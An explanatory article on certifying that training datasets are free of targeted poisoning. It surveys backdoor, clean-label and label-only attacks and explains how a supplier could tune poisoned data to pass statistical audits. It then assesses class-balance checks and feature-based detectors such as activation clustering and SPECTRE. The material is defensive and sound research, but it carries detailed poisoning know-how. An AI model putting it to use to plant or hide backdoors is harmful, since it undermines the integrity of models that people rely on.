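# Showing that a training set is free of targeted poisoning: balance checks, feature audits, detection functions and their limits

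## Targeted poisoning and the claims a certificate could make

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general. Targeted poisoning leaves the model working normally for almost everyone but makes it err, or act as the attacker wants, on inputs the attacker has chosen. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Developers now gather training data from the open web, paid annotators and vendors, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that these methods invite contributions from strangers. Someone who buys, trains on or regulates a dataset may therefore want a certificate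 that it is clean. The claims that certificate could honestly make depend on how poisoning works.

### How a few altered examples plant an error

An image classifier learns from a training set, a large collection of pictures, each labelled with its class. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs each picture through the formula, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. For pictures x_i with labels z_i, a classifier F with parameters Θ, and a loss function L that measures the gap, training aims to find the Θ that minimises the sum of L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over all the examples, and planted labels enter this sum in the same way as honest ones.

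*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated targeted poisoning on a classifier that distinguished stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting classifier misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a classifier trained without the poisoned pictures. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow square is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor.

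### What the attacker aims at

A backdoor requires the attacker to alter both the training data and, later, the input to the model in use, but it works on pictures the attacker had not seen when poisoning the data. Other poisoning attacks aim at one particular input that nobody alters. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a luggage scanner whose attacker wants a single suitcase classified as safe. The attacker changes a small part of the training set, human reviewers find nothing odd in the images, and the scanner passes its tests and appears to work until that suitcase arrives. In experiments, Geiping and colleagues caused such errors in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by altering 0.1% of the images.

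Under favourable conditions, a single poisoned image is enough. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) retrained only the last layer of an existing image model, using 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target picture, the model misclassified the target every time. Retraining all the layers made the attack harder, and with 50 poisoned images it succeeded in at most 60% of cases.

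Availability poisoning, NIST's term for poisoning that lowers accuracy across the board, is a separate problem. For example, an attacker might feed a spam filter messages that teach it to block legitimate mail until its users give up on it. NIST notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal such attacks, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. NIST lists backdoors beside targeted poisoning, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a subset of it. The broader definition suits certification, since a backdoor and a poison aimed at one suitcase both leave overall performance intact.

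### What the attacker changes

A poisoned example can differ from a clean one in its picture, its label or both, and this determines which inspections could find it. The stop signs with yellow squares had an altered picture and a false label, so anyone who opens one of those files sees a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the field's term for this, "dirty-label", though "wrong-label" is plainer.

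Clean-label poison alters an image slightly and keeps a label that looks correct to a person, so the attacker needs no influence over the labelling. Shafahi and colleagues observe that an attacker could leave such images on the web for a scraper to collect. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, asked people to pick out clean examples from poisoned sets. The inspectors did well where labels had been changed, though they still missed many of the poisons. They did about as well as random selection on clean-label poison.

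Label-only poison changes labels and leaves every picture unaltered. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that this is enough to plant a backdoor, which researchers had generally thought impossible because no training picture would contain the trigger. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, made the trigger work on 99.4% of the pictures tested, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.8%. The paper considers crowd-sourced annotation, where a group of colluding workers could supply the labels and the data owner already expects them to be a little noisy. Proof that every image is authentic therefore doesn't rule out this attack, just as verifying every label doesn't rule out clean-label poison.

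None of the targeted kinds of poisoning reliably shows up in test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the trained model classifies correctly. If the attacker wants one picture misread and that picture is among 10,000 test images, the error lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Usually the picture is not in the test set at all. A backdoor is meant to cause errors only on pictures with the trigger, and a clean test set contains none. Poisoning can also have small side effects that raise or lower accuracy. Test accuracy in the dog-and-fish experiments fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign classifier on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean pictures, compared with 72.7% for its counterpart without the backdoor.

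The label-only attack has the most visible effect. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it with 1,500 false labels, and clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. This three-point drop would be a clue to someone who knew the accuracy with unpoisoned labels, but a data owner who holds only the poisoned labels doesn't have that baseline.

### Three claims that sound alike

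A certificate might state any of the following:

- Claim A: the training set contains no poisoned example.
- Claim B: the training set contains at most k poisoned examples.
- Claim C: up to k poisoned examples may be present, but they could not have changed this prediction.

Claim A is about the history of the data. The direct evidence for it would be a provenance record, which documents where each example came from and who changed it. The record would have to cover the whole set and show that no untrusted party supplied or changed any example. Detection could replace the record only if it flagged every poisoned example from every attack, including unpublished attacks.

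Researchers disagree about whether such a check can exist. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one assumes something about the attack. If many honest photographs of speed-limit signs happened to include a yellow sticker, a classifier would learn much the same rule as it would from poisoned ones, and no one could tell from the pictures alone whether the rule was intended. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, that poisoning that works must leave a statistical trace. Their proof assumes that the clean data would be equally probable in any order and that the source was clean at some earlier point, and it guarantees only a test that does better than guessing. It also covers only poisoning that takes effect, so even if its assumptions hold, it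 supports something narrower than claim A.

Claim B requires either a known error rate or a count of the examples that outsiders could have altered. The error rate can come from a detection function, which gives each training example a suspicion score and flags those beyond a threshold. If it catches 90% of the poison and has caught 1,350 poisoned examples, about 150 remain. But the 90% has to hold for the attack that is actually present, and researchers measure it on attacks they planted themselves. For the count, *SAGE* (2026) repeats an estimate that someone could have controlled 0.01% of web-scale image collections such as LAION-400M by buying expired domain names that the collections still pointed to. In a set of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. A bound of that size is valid but not very reassuring, because a single image was enough in the dog-and-fish experiments and a small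 number of documents can be enough to poison a language model.

Claim C allows that the training set may contain poison. It rests on a mathematical proof about the training procedure, so nobody has to inspect the data. One family of methods that NIST describes splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. A poisoned example sits in one part and can change at most one vote, so a prediction with a wide enough majority stays the same under any k changes to the training set. The largest such k is the prediction's certified radius. The guarantee covers a single prediction by a model trained this way. A vendor who sells a dataset therefore cannot issue claim C alone, because the buyer may train on the data with a method the proof does not cover.

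Claims B and C are most useful together. If at most 20 examples are poisoned and a given prediction withstands any 20 changes, that prediction is safe. With claim B alone, 20 poisoned examples might be enough to do harm, and claim C alone doesn't rule out a 21st. Claim A is claim B with k set to zero, which makes it much harder to support. People make it anyway because buyers want to read that there is no poison.

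### Who the attacker is

In most of the research, an outsider poisons an honest owner's data. The outsider might post images that the owner will collect, take annotation work, or, as Shafahi and colleagues suggest, email people inside an organisation whose spam filter learns from its mail. The owner wants to find the poison and decides which checks to run. NIST considers such attacks difficult to mount in practice but lists some that happened. In one, somebody submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform. The malware-detection service VirusTotal kept learning from new submissions and began to misclassify that family.

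A supplier who controls the whole dataset and wants it to pass is a harder opponent. Gu and colleagues describe a similar commercial case, in which a customer accepts a trained network only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on private test data, and a malicious trainer builds the backdoor to meet that condition. The same reasoning applies to a dataset that must pass a published check, because the supplier can run the check at home and revise the poison until nothing is flagged. A supplier is almost by default an informed attacker, meaning one who knows which check the other side will run.

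The supplier may also provide the data used to check the training set. Many checks compare the training data with a clean reference set, a smaller group of examples that the checker trusts. Zeng and colleagues found that one detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it used 100 clean reference images, and 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. An owner guarding against an outside attacker can try to protect 100 images, but a buyer whose only source is the supplier has no trusted images to protect. The buyer also has only the supplier's word for the provenance record until somebody else confirms it.

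### How to measure a check

Any check divides a training set into flagged and unflagged examples, with poisoned and clean ones in each group. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

In Dey and Islam's experiment, 1,500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had labels planted so that a model trained on them would classify trucks with a trigger as deer. One audit used an image model that had not been trained on the labels to compare each image with the average of its labelled class. The other, a published method called SPECTRE, looked for anomalies in the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. The percentages are calculated from the experiment's counts.

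| | Label-comparison audit | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, flagged | 1,350 | 1,445 |
| Poisoned, missed | 150 | 55 |
| Clean, flagged | 69 | 8,555 |
| Clean, kept | 48,431 | 39,945 |
| True positive rate | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| False positive rate | 0.14% | 17.6% |
| Precision | 95.1% | 14.5% |

SPECTRE catches somewhat more of the poison but discards 124 times as many clean images. Its false positive rate is 17.6%, and clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 32 to 1, so about six in every seven images it flags are clean.

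The attack success rate measures the trained model rather than the check. It is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, such as the share of trucks with the trigger that it classifies as deer. The rate is above zero even without poisoning, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes. Dey and Islam measured this baseline by training on clean labels and got 0.1% for trucks classified as deer but 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. Without the baseline, a success rate of 6% after a defence could mean that the defence failed or that it worked completely.

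All the counts in the table depend on the threshold, but two scores summarise a detection function across every threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detection function scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the precision averaged over the thresholds at which each poisoned example is first flagged. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of the data that is poisoned, 0.03 in this case, so AUPRC values are not comparable between datasets with different shares of poison.

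Even with an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the clean images rank above a poisoned one. Here that is 2,425 images, more than all the poison in the set. AUROC and AUPRC can also rank two checks differently. On the dog-and-cat version of the attack, Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.959 and an AUPRC of 0.353 for Confident Learning, a standard method for finding mislabelled data, and 0.951 and 0.727 for their own audit. They then used each method to delete 2,728 images and retrained the model. The attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit, so the method with the higher AUROC gave worse protection.

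In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that AUROC gives every ranking mistake equal weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. They argue that the choice between them should depend on how much harm different errors do, not on how rare the target is, so AUPRC is not automatically the better score for rare poison. Mistakes near the top matter most to someone who can delete only a limited number of images. For claim A, the worst mistake is to leave a single poisoned example unflagged among the least suspicious, and a detection function can score close to 1 on both measures while making this mistake.

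## Class balance and distribution checks

The quickest checks measure the training set as a whole rather than scoring individual examples. They count its classes, sources and duplicates, or compare its averages with those of data the checker trusts. An owner can run them in minutes without training a model.

### Counting classes, sources and copies

Relabelling an image moves it from one class to another, so false labels can change the class counts. How noticeable the change is depends on how much the counts vary by chance. Suppose someone collects 50,000 images at random from a source in which ten classes are equally common. Each class should have about 5,000 images. The standard deviation of a class count, its typical distance from that average, is √(50,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 67. An attacker who relabels 150 images of other animals as deer raises the deer count by about 2.2 standard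 deviations. In clean data, the count for any given class is at least that far from its average about 2.5% of the time. With ten classes, more than a fifth of clean datasets would contain at least one such class.

A chi-squared test squares each of the ten gaps, divides each square by the expected count and adds up the results. The total averages 9 on clean data and must exceed 16.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 150 relabelled images add about 5 if they come evenly from the other nine classes, which usually leaves the total below the threshold. If they all come from one class, they add 9, and the test has roughly a 50% chance of detecting them.

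Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied how class imbalance affects backdoors and the methods for detecting them. They found that poisoning 0.3% of a balanced CIFAR-10, or 150 of 50,000 images, was enough to make the trigger work on 100.0% of the test images that carried it.

The curated CIFAR-10 set has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so a count of 5,150 would reveal the relabelling. An owner can use this check only if they know the correct totals from a source other than the labels. The check also detects only net changes, because a class that gains as many images as it loses keeps the same count. Clean-label poison does not change the counts, however much of it there is, because each altered image stays in its correct class.

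Counting labels separately for each source is more sensitive than counting them across the whole dataset. Suppose 100 annotators each label 500 of the 50,000 images, assigned at random. Each annotator should label about 50 images as deer, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If one annotator supplied all 150 false deer labels, that person's count would be about 200, or 22 standard deviations too high. If all 100 annotators colluded and shared the false labels equally, each count would rise by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. Source counts can therefore expose one careless attacker but not a large colluding group, and they work only if the record of who labelled what is accurate.

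A duplicate search compares short fingerprints computed from the files, or measures the distance between images to find near-copies. It can find a picture that appears under two labels, or a suspicious item repeated many times. The search misses a poisoned image that appears only once if the unaltered original is not in the set.

### Comparing the data with a reference sample

Two-sample tests estimate how surprising the difference between two groups of data would be if both came from the same population. Here one group is the training set and the other is a clean reference set. Welch's t-test compares the averages of a single numerical feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or the age of a person in a table of records. If the training set has n₁ examples with mean m₁ and variance s₁², and the reference set has n₂ examples with mean m₂ and variance s₂², the test statistic is

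t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The numerator is the gap between the averages, and the denominator is the typical gap that chance alone would produce. The checker chooses a significance level, often 5%, which is the share of clean datasets the test will wrongly flag. At 5%, the test flags the training set if t is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, provided both samples are large. Levene's test similarly compares variances. The checker normally runs these tests on one feature at a time.

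A small amount of poison barely changes a feature's mean. If a share p of the training set is poisoned, and each poisoned example lies D standard deviations from the mean on some feature, the mean moves by p × D standard deviations. With 150 poisoned images in 50,000 and a reference set of 1,000, D has to be about 21 for the expected value of t to reach the threshold. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so if its standard deviation is 60, no value can be much more than four standard deviations from the mean. A trigger that brightens a corner pixel by two standard deviations would move t by about 0.2.

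Comparing whole distributions doesn't solve the problem. For each value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each sample that falls below it, then takes the largest gap. Poisoning 0.3% of the training set can change these shares by at most 0.3 percentage points, but the test flags a set of this size only when the gap reaches about 4.3 points. A larger reference set lowers this threshold, but it also makes the test flag small, harmless differences in how the two samples were collected.

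### When the supplier knows the reference sample

These calculations assume that the attacker ignores the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) considered a supplier who takes it into account. The supplier has to convince an auditor that a model is accurate while keeping the model and its training data secret. Some earlier researchers had proposed adding statistical tests on the training data to such audits. Luck and colleagues proved that, for any significance level, the supplier can assemble a harmful training set that passes Welch's t-test on every feature. In one experiment, a model scored above 99% on the auditor's data and below 30% on new data from the same population.

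The proof requires the supplier to know the reference sample before the training set is final and to control the whole set, including its size. Each feature must also have a highest and a lowest possible value.

The result also extends to tests other than Welch's. It covers any statistic f that meets two requirements:

- To within a small error γ, the checker could calculate f from a normalised histogram, which records what share of the examples falls in each range of values.
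- Adding one example to a set of n examples changes this histogram-based value by at most c/n, for some fixed number c.

For any such statistic and any tolerance ε greater than 2γ, the supplier can bring the value of f on the harmful training set within ε of its value on the reference sample. Averages and standard deviations qualify, including those calculated within a subgroup. Luck and colleagues argue that most sensible tests qualify too. A little noise in the data can change the result of a test that fails the first requirement, and a single example can change the result of one that fails the second. The stability that makes a test usable on unpoisoned data therefore also makes it possible for the supplier to pass the test with a harmful training set.

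One step of the proof also applies to ordinary poisoning. Adding m examples to a set of n changes the histogram-based value by at most c × m/n. For an average, c is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest possible values. An outsider who adds 150 images to 50,000 can therefore move a feature's average by at most 0.3% of its range, and needs no knowledge of the reference sample to stay within that limit.

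Luck and colleagues also ran Welch's and Levene's tests on harmful training sets built from US census employment records. At the 5% level, the tests flagged none of the harmful sets, though they would be expected to flag about 5% of honest ones. The harmful sets resembled the reference sample more closely than honest sets did. For the ages of people in one of the two label groups, t was 0.003 for the harmful data and 0.652 for the honest data. A match that close might make an auditor suspicious, but an auditor sees only one training set and cannot compare averages over many runs. The supplier can also make the match less close, at some risk of failing the accuracy audit.

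The theorem does not rule out detection, and Luck and colleagues leave open whether other statistical tests could work. The theorem does not cover a search for exact copies, either within the training set or between it and the reference sample, because such a search works on individual examples. The harm they studied also differs from a backdoor, since their model was right on the known sample and wrong elsewhere. Their proof that the training data causes this behaviour covers only decision trees grown until every final branch holds a single class. The weakness of the tests does carry over to targeted poisoning.

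They propose drawing the reference sample after the supplier has committed to the model and the data, so that the supplier cannot tailor either to the sample. The supplier is then no longer guaranteed to pass, but Welch's test is no more sensitive to 150 poisoned images, because the calculation with D is the same for a fresh sample as for an old one.

### How imbalance affects attacks and detectors

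Much real data is far from balanced. Lin and colleagues cite medical datasets in which healthy samples can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1. They measure this with the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Researchers studied the effect of class imbalance on poisoning by deleting images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. In one version, they kept the first class whole and cut the other nine to the same smaller size. They added a trigger to a few images from the small classes and relabelled those images as the large class. With 18 poisoned images, attack success rose as the imbalance ratio went from 1 to 200.

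This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because deleting images also makes the poison a larger share of the remaining data. At a ratio of 200 the set shrinks to roughly 6,300 images, so 18 poisoned images go from 0.03% of the data to 0.3%. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 0.3% poison in both sets, and the imbalanced set was still more vulnerable. They found the same with faint triggers. All nine attacks they tried at this rate succeeded more often at a ratio of 200 than on balanced data, by 6 to 23 percentage points. The success rate of BadNets, the visible-patch attack from the stop-sign experiment, rose from 13.8% to 21.8%. Their explanation is that a model trained mostly on one class already tends to predict that class, so the trigger needs less influence to produce that prediction.

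Class imbalance adds little to attacks with stronger triggers. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% poison and a trigger of ordinary strength, BadNets succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at every imbalance ratio, including on the balanced set. In these experiments, balancing the classes reduced the success of weak attacks but did not protect against one that already worked.

The effect also depends on which classes the attacker uses. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) considers an attacker who controls the training process and picks images to poison at random. Few of those images come from rare classes, so the model has trouble learning to misclassify rare classes when the trigger appears. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports a clean-label attack on four target classes. When the poisoned images were chosen at random, the attack succeeded 48.1% of the time for a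 class of 1,500 images, 43.9% for 900, 1.7% for 300 and 16.3% for 150. Larger classes were mostly easier to target, but the 150-image class was easier than the 300-image class, and the classes presumably differed in more than size.

Imbalance had a larger effect on detection. Lin and colleagues ran three published detectors on the imbalanced MNIST sets, each poisoned with BadNets. Activation clustering groups a trained model's internal signals. ASSET trains a model to respond differently to clean and poisoned examples, and SCALE-UP flags images whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied. The table gives their true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) as percentages.

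| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering, TPR / FPR | ASSET, TPR / FPR | SCALE-UP, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8 / 10.4 | 88.1 / 38.0 | 98.9 / 17.5 |
| 10 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 100.0 / 56.8 |
| 100 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 100.0 / 84.3 |
| 200 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

As the ratio rises, activation clustering misses more of the poison. SCALE-UP catches all of it up to a ratio of 100, but at that ratio it also flags 84.3% of the clean images. If 0.3% of the set is poisoned, that is about 280 false alarms for each poisoned image. At a ratio of 200, all three detectors flag almost nothing, so their output on a backdoored set looks like a good detector's output on a clean one.

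Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to reliance on statistics computed over the whole set or whole classes. The largest class dominates these statistics, and the small classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. They add that clean images look poisoned to SCALE-UP when the model is biased towards the largest class, because its predictions for those images are also stable.

A shortage of images may explain part of the decline. At a ratio of 200, each small MNIST class has about 30 images, and an equally small balanced set might also weaken detection. Lin and colleagues ran the competing detectors at the recommended settings, without retuning them for imbalance. They were also promoting a detector of their own, Randomized Probability Perturbation, which scores each image by how much the model's output changes under random noise. It held up better than the others, but on CIFAR-10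 its true positive rate against BadNets still fell from 98.5% on balanced data to 83.3% at a ratio of 200, and its false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 14.3%.

Proofs that a few poisoned examples cannot change a prediction also cover fewer predictions when the data is imbalanced. Lin and colleagues tested the voting method on CIFAR-10, with the data split among 50 models. The share of test images guaranteed to be classified correctly despite nine flipped labels was 56.2% on balanced data and 14.8% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Scarcity is a plausible cause here as well, since a small class then has only 25 images to spread over 50 models.

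### Rebalancing by oversampling

An owner might respond by balancing the data before training. A common method is oversampling, which repeats examples from the smaller classes until every class is as large as the largest. This repeats any poisoned examples in those classes along with the clean ones. If the largest class has N examples and a smaller class has n, each example in the smaller class appears N/n times after oversampling. For the smallest class, N/n is the imbalance ratio.

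If a training set has one class of 6,000 images and nine classes of 30, three poisoned images labelled as one of the small classes make up 0.05% of the 6,270 images. Oversampling the small classes to 6,000 images each repeats every image in them 200 times, so the new set of 60,000 contains 600 poisoned copies, or 1%. The poisoned images still make up 10% of their class, but their share of the whole training set has grown about 21 times.

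Oversampling the smaller classes dilutes poison labelled as the largest class. In the MNIST experiment, there would still be 18 relabelled images after oversampling, but the training set would grow almost tenfold, so their share would drop from 0.3% to 0.03%. Oversampling could therefore weaken the attack that Lin and colleagues studied and strengthen one that places its poison in a rare class, such as an uncommon warning sign.

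No study found so far measures how oversampling affects attack success. In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues used logit adjustment, which corrects the model's class scores for how common each class is. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, it lowered attack success from 100.0% to 97.4% at an imbalance ratio of 100, and from 99.7% to 94.3% at a ratio of 200. This correction left the backdoor almost intact, but it did not repeat any examples, and the poisoned examples carried the label of the largest class.

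The owner should search for duplicates before oversampling, because afterwards the search returns thousands of harmless copies. Oversampling also makes a certificate that at most three examples are poisoned false if each of the three then appears 200 times. The owner has to state the bound for the original examples, and anyone who combines it with a proof about training has to check whether the proof counts poisoned examples before or after oversampling.

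### What a balanced training set is evidence of

Balance does make the results of other checks more informative. On balanced CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 97.8% of the BadNets poison and flagged 2.8% of the clean images. At an imbalance ratio of only 2, it caught 56.1% and flagged 16.1%, and at a ratio of 200 it caught none. If an owner runs it on balanced data and finds nothing, they have some reason to think this particular attack is absent, but the same result on the most imbalanced data gives no such reason.

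That benefit doesn't extend to every attack. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, activation clustering on balanced CIFAR-10 caught 9.3% of the poison and flagged 26.7% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing images at random. Balance alone is not evidence that poison is absent. Lin and colleagues planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 sets that were balanced before the poisoning, and all ten worked more than 90% of the time.

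## Searching for poison in a trained model's features

A small trigger barely moves the average brightness of a pixel, but a model can only learn the attacker's labels by responding to it. Many audits therefore train a model on the suspect data and look for the poison in the model's internal signals. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the whole suspect set, including any poison.
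2. Run every training image through the classifier and record the outputs of one inner layer, usually a late one. These numbers are the image's features.
3. Group the images by class.
4. Within each class, look for a smaller group whose features differ from the rest.

The audit uses the classifier itself as the feature extractor and needs no clean reference set. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain why features might separate poisoned images from clean ones. A backdoored model gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but it relies on different evidence for each, and its inner layers should reflect the difference. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each MNIST class and divided the classes, they put 58.6% of the images in the correct group using raw pixels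 and 99.97% using features.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, takes the outputs of the last hidden layer and reduces them to ten numbers per image. The reduction uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. An algorithm called 2-means then divides each class into two clusters. If h_i is the reduced feature list of image i, the algorithm looks for clusters C₁ and C₂, with averages m₁ and m₂, that minimise

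Σ_{i in C₁} ‖h_i − m₁‖² + Σ_{i in C₂} ‖h_i − m₂‖²

Two-cluster k-means starts from two provisional centres. It assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of the images assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing.

This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, because the method fixes the number at two and splitting a group reduces the sum whether or not the group has a natural division. For example, the squared distances of the evenly spaced numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 from their average add up to 5. Splitting them into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and measuring from each pair's own average, cuts the sum to 1. The checker therefore needs a second test to decide whether the smaller cluster is poison, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

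The test that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes. In the experiments, the smaller cluster in a poisoned class made up roughly the same share of the class as the poisoned examples did, while clean classes often split fairly evenly. The checker decides what share of a class an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster below that share.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. For each image, let a_i be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b_i its average distance to the images in the other cluster. Then

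s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and the class's score is the average of s_i. A score near 1 means two compact clusters far apart, and a score near 0 means no clear division. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so no threshold separated them completely.

In their most reliable but slowest test, Chen and colleagues retrained the model without the suspect cluster and used it to classify the excluded images. They divided the number of images that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

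The 2018 results were almost perfect on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. But poison made up 10% to 33% of the affected classes, far more than the roughly 3% of a class that is enough to plant a backdoor in CIFAR-10. Activation clustering also works only if poisoned and clean images differ more than the natural subgroups in a class do, such as pedestrian-crossing and road-dip signs within a class of warning signs. Chen and colleagues tested mixed classes of this kind and still identified at least 99.9% of images correctly.

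Later users usually choose the size test because it needs no retraining. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Without this threshold, the method would report a suspicious cluster in every clean class. Even with it, the method would have flagged 30% of the images in two of Chen and colleagues' clean classes, which split 70/30. It can also miss the poison in a class that is half poisoned, because such a class can split evenly.

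### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of dividing the class. For a class of n images with feature lists R(x_i), the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the average feature list R̂ and subtract it from each image's features.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the centred features vary most.
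3. Give each image the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the checker expects in the class, and retrain.

For example, suppose a class has five images with two features each, and the fifth image is poisoned. The average feature vector is (10, 11). The features vary most along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), where the squared distances from the average add up to 600, compared with 250 at right angles to v.

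| Image | Features | Minus the average | Distance along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (0, 6) | (−10, −5) | −10 | 100 |
| Clean 2 | (8, 0) | (−2, −11) | −10 | 100 |
| Clean 3 | (2, 17) | (−8, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean 4 | (18, 5) | (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (22, 27) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

The poisoned image's distance is 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 = 20, and its score is four times the next highest. A checker who expected one poisoned image would correctly remove it.

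The method depends on the poison being far enough from the clean images to determine v. If poison makes up a share ε of the class and its average lies a distance D from the clean average, it adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. This added variance must exceed the natural variation in every other direction. Tran and colleagues prove that it does if D² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction and ε is below one half. Some threshold then puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The guarantee requires D to be about 11σ when poison is 5% of the class and about 24σ when it is 1%, though the method may work at shorter distances.

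In the original experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one CIFAR-10 class. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, yet after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Disabling a backdoor therefore does not show that the training set is free of poison.

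### SPECTRE

Clean images can vary so much in a direction unrelated to the poison that the spectral score measures distance along that direction instead. In the five-image example, doubling the clean images' spread at right angles to v raises the sum of squares there from 250 to 1,000, more than the 600 along v. The clean images then score 100, 100, 400 and 400, and the poisoned image scores 0.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this often happens with real features. Their method first estimates how the clean images vary, then rescales the features so that this variation is equal in all directions:

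1. Centre the features and keep only their k strongest directions. Hayase and colleagues' features had 4,096 numbers but each class had only about 5,000 images, too few to estimate variation in all 4,096 directions.
2. Estimate the clean images' mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, which records how much the features vary and vary together. The estimator is robust, meaning that a small share of abnormal examples cannot shift its result far.
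3. Rescale, or "whiten", each image's features: h̃_i = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h_i − μ̂). The clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so the poison's direction stands out.
4. Calculate Σ̃, the average of h̃_i h̃_iᵀ over the class, and give each image the score

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

5. Remove the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones.

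In the formula, I is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance of the rescaled features in any direction. α controls how much weight the directions with the most variance get. When α is zero, the score is the average squared distance over all k directions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the direction of largest variance alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the stretched example, if the estimator recovers the clean mean and covariance exactly, the poisoned image scores 24.6 and the clean ones score about 1.

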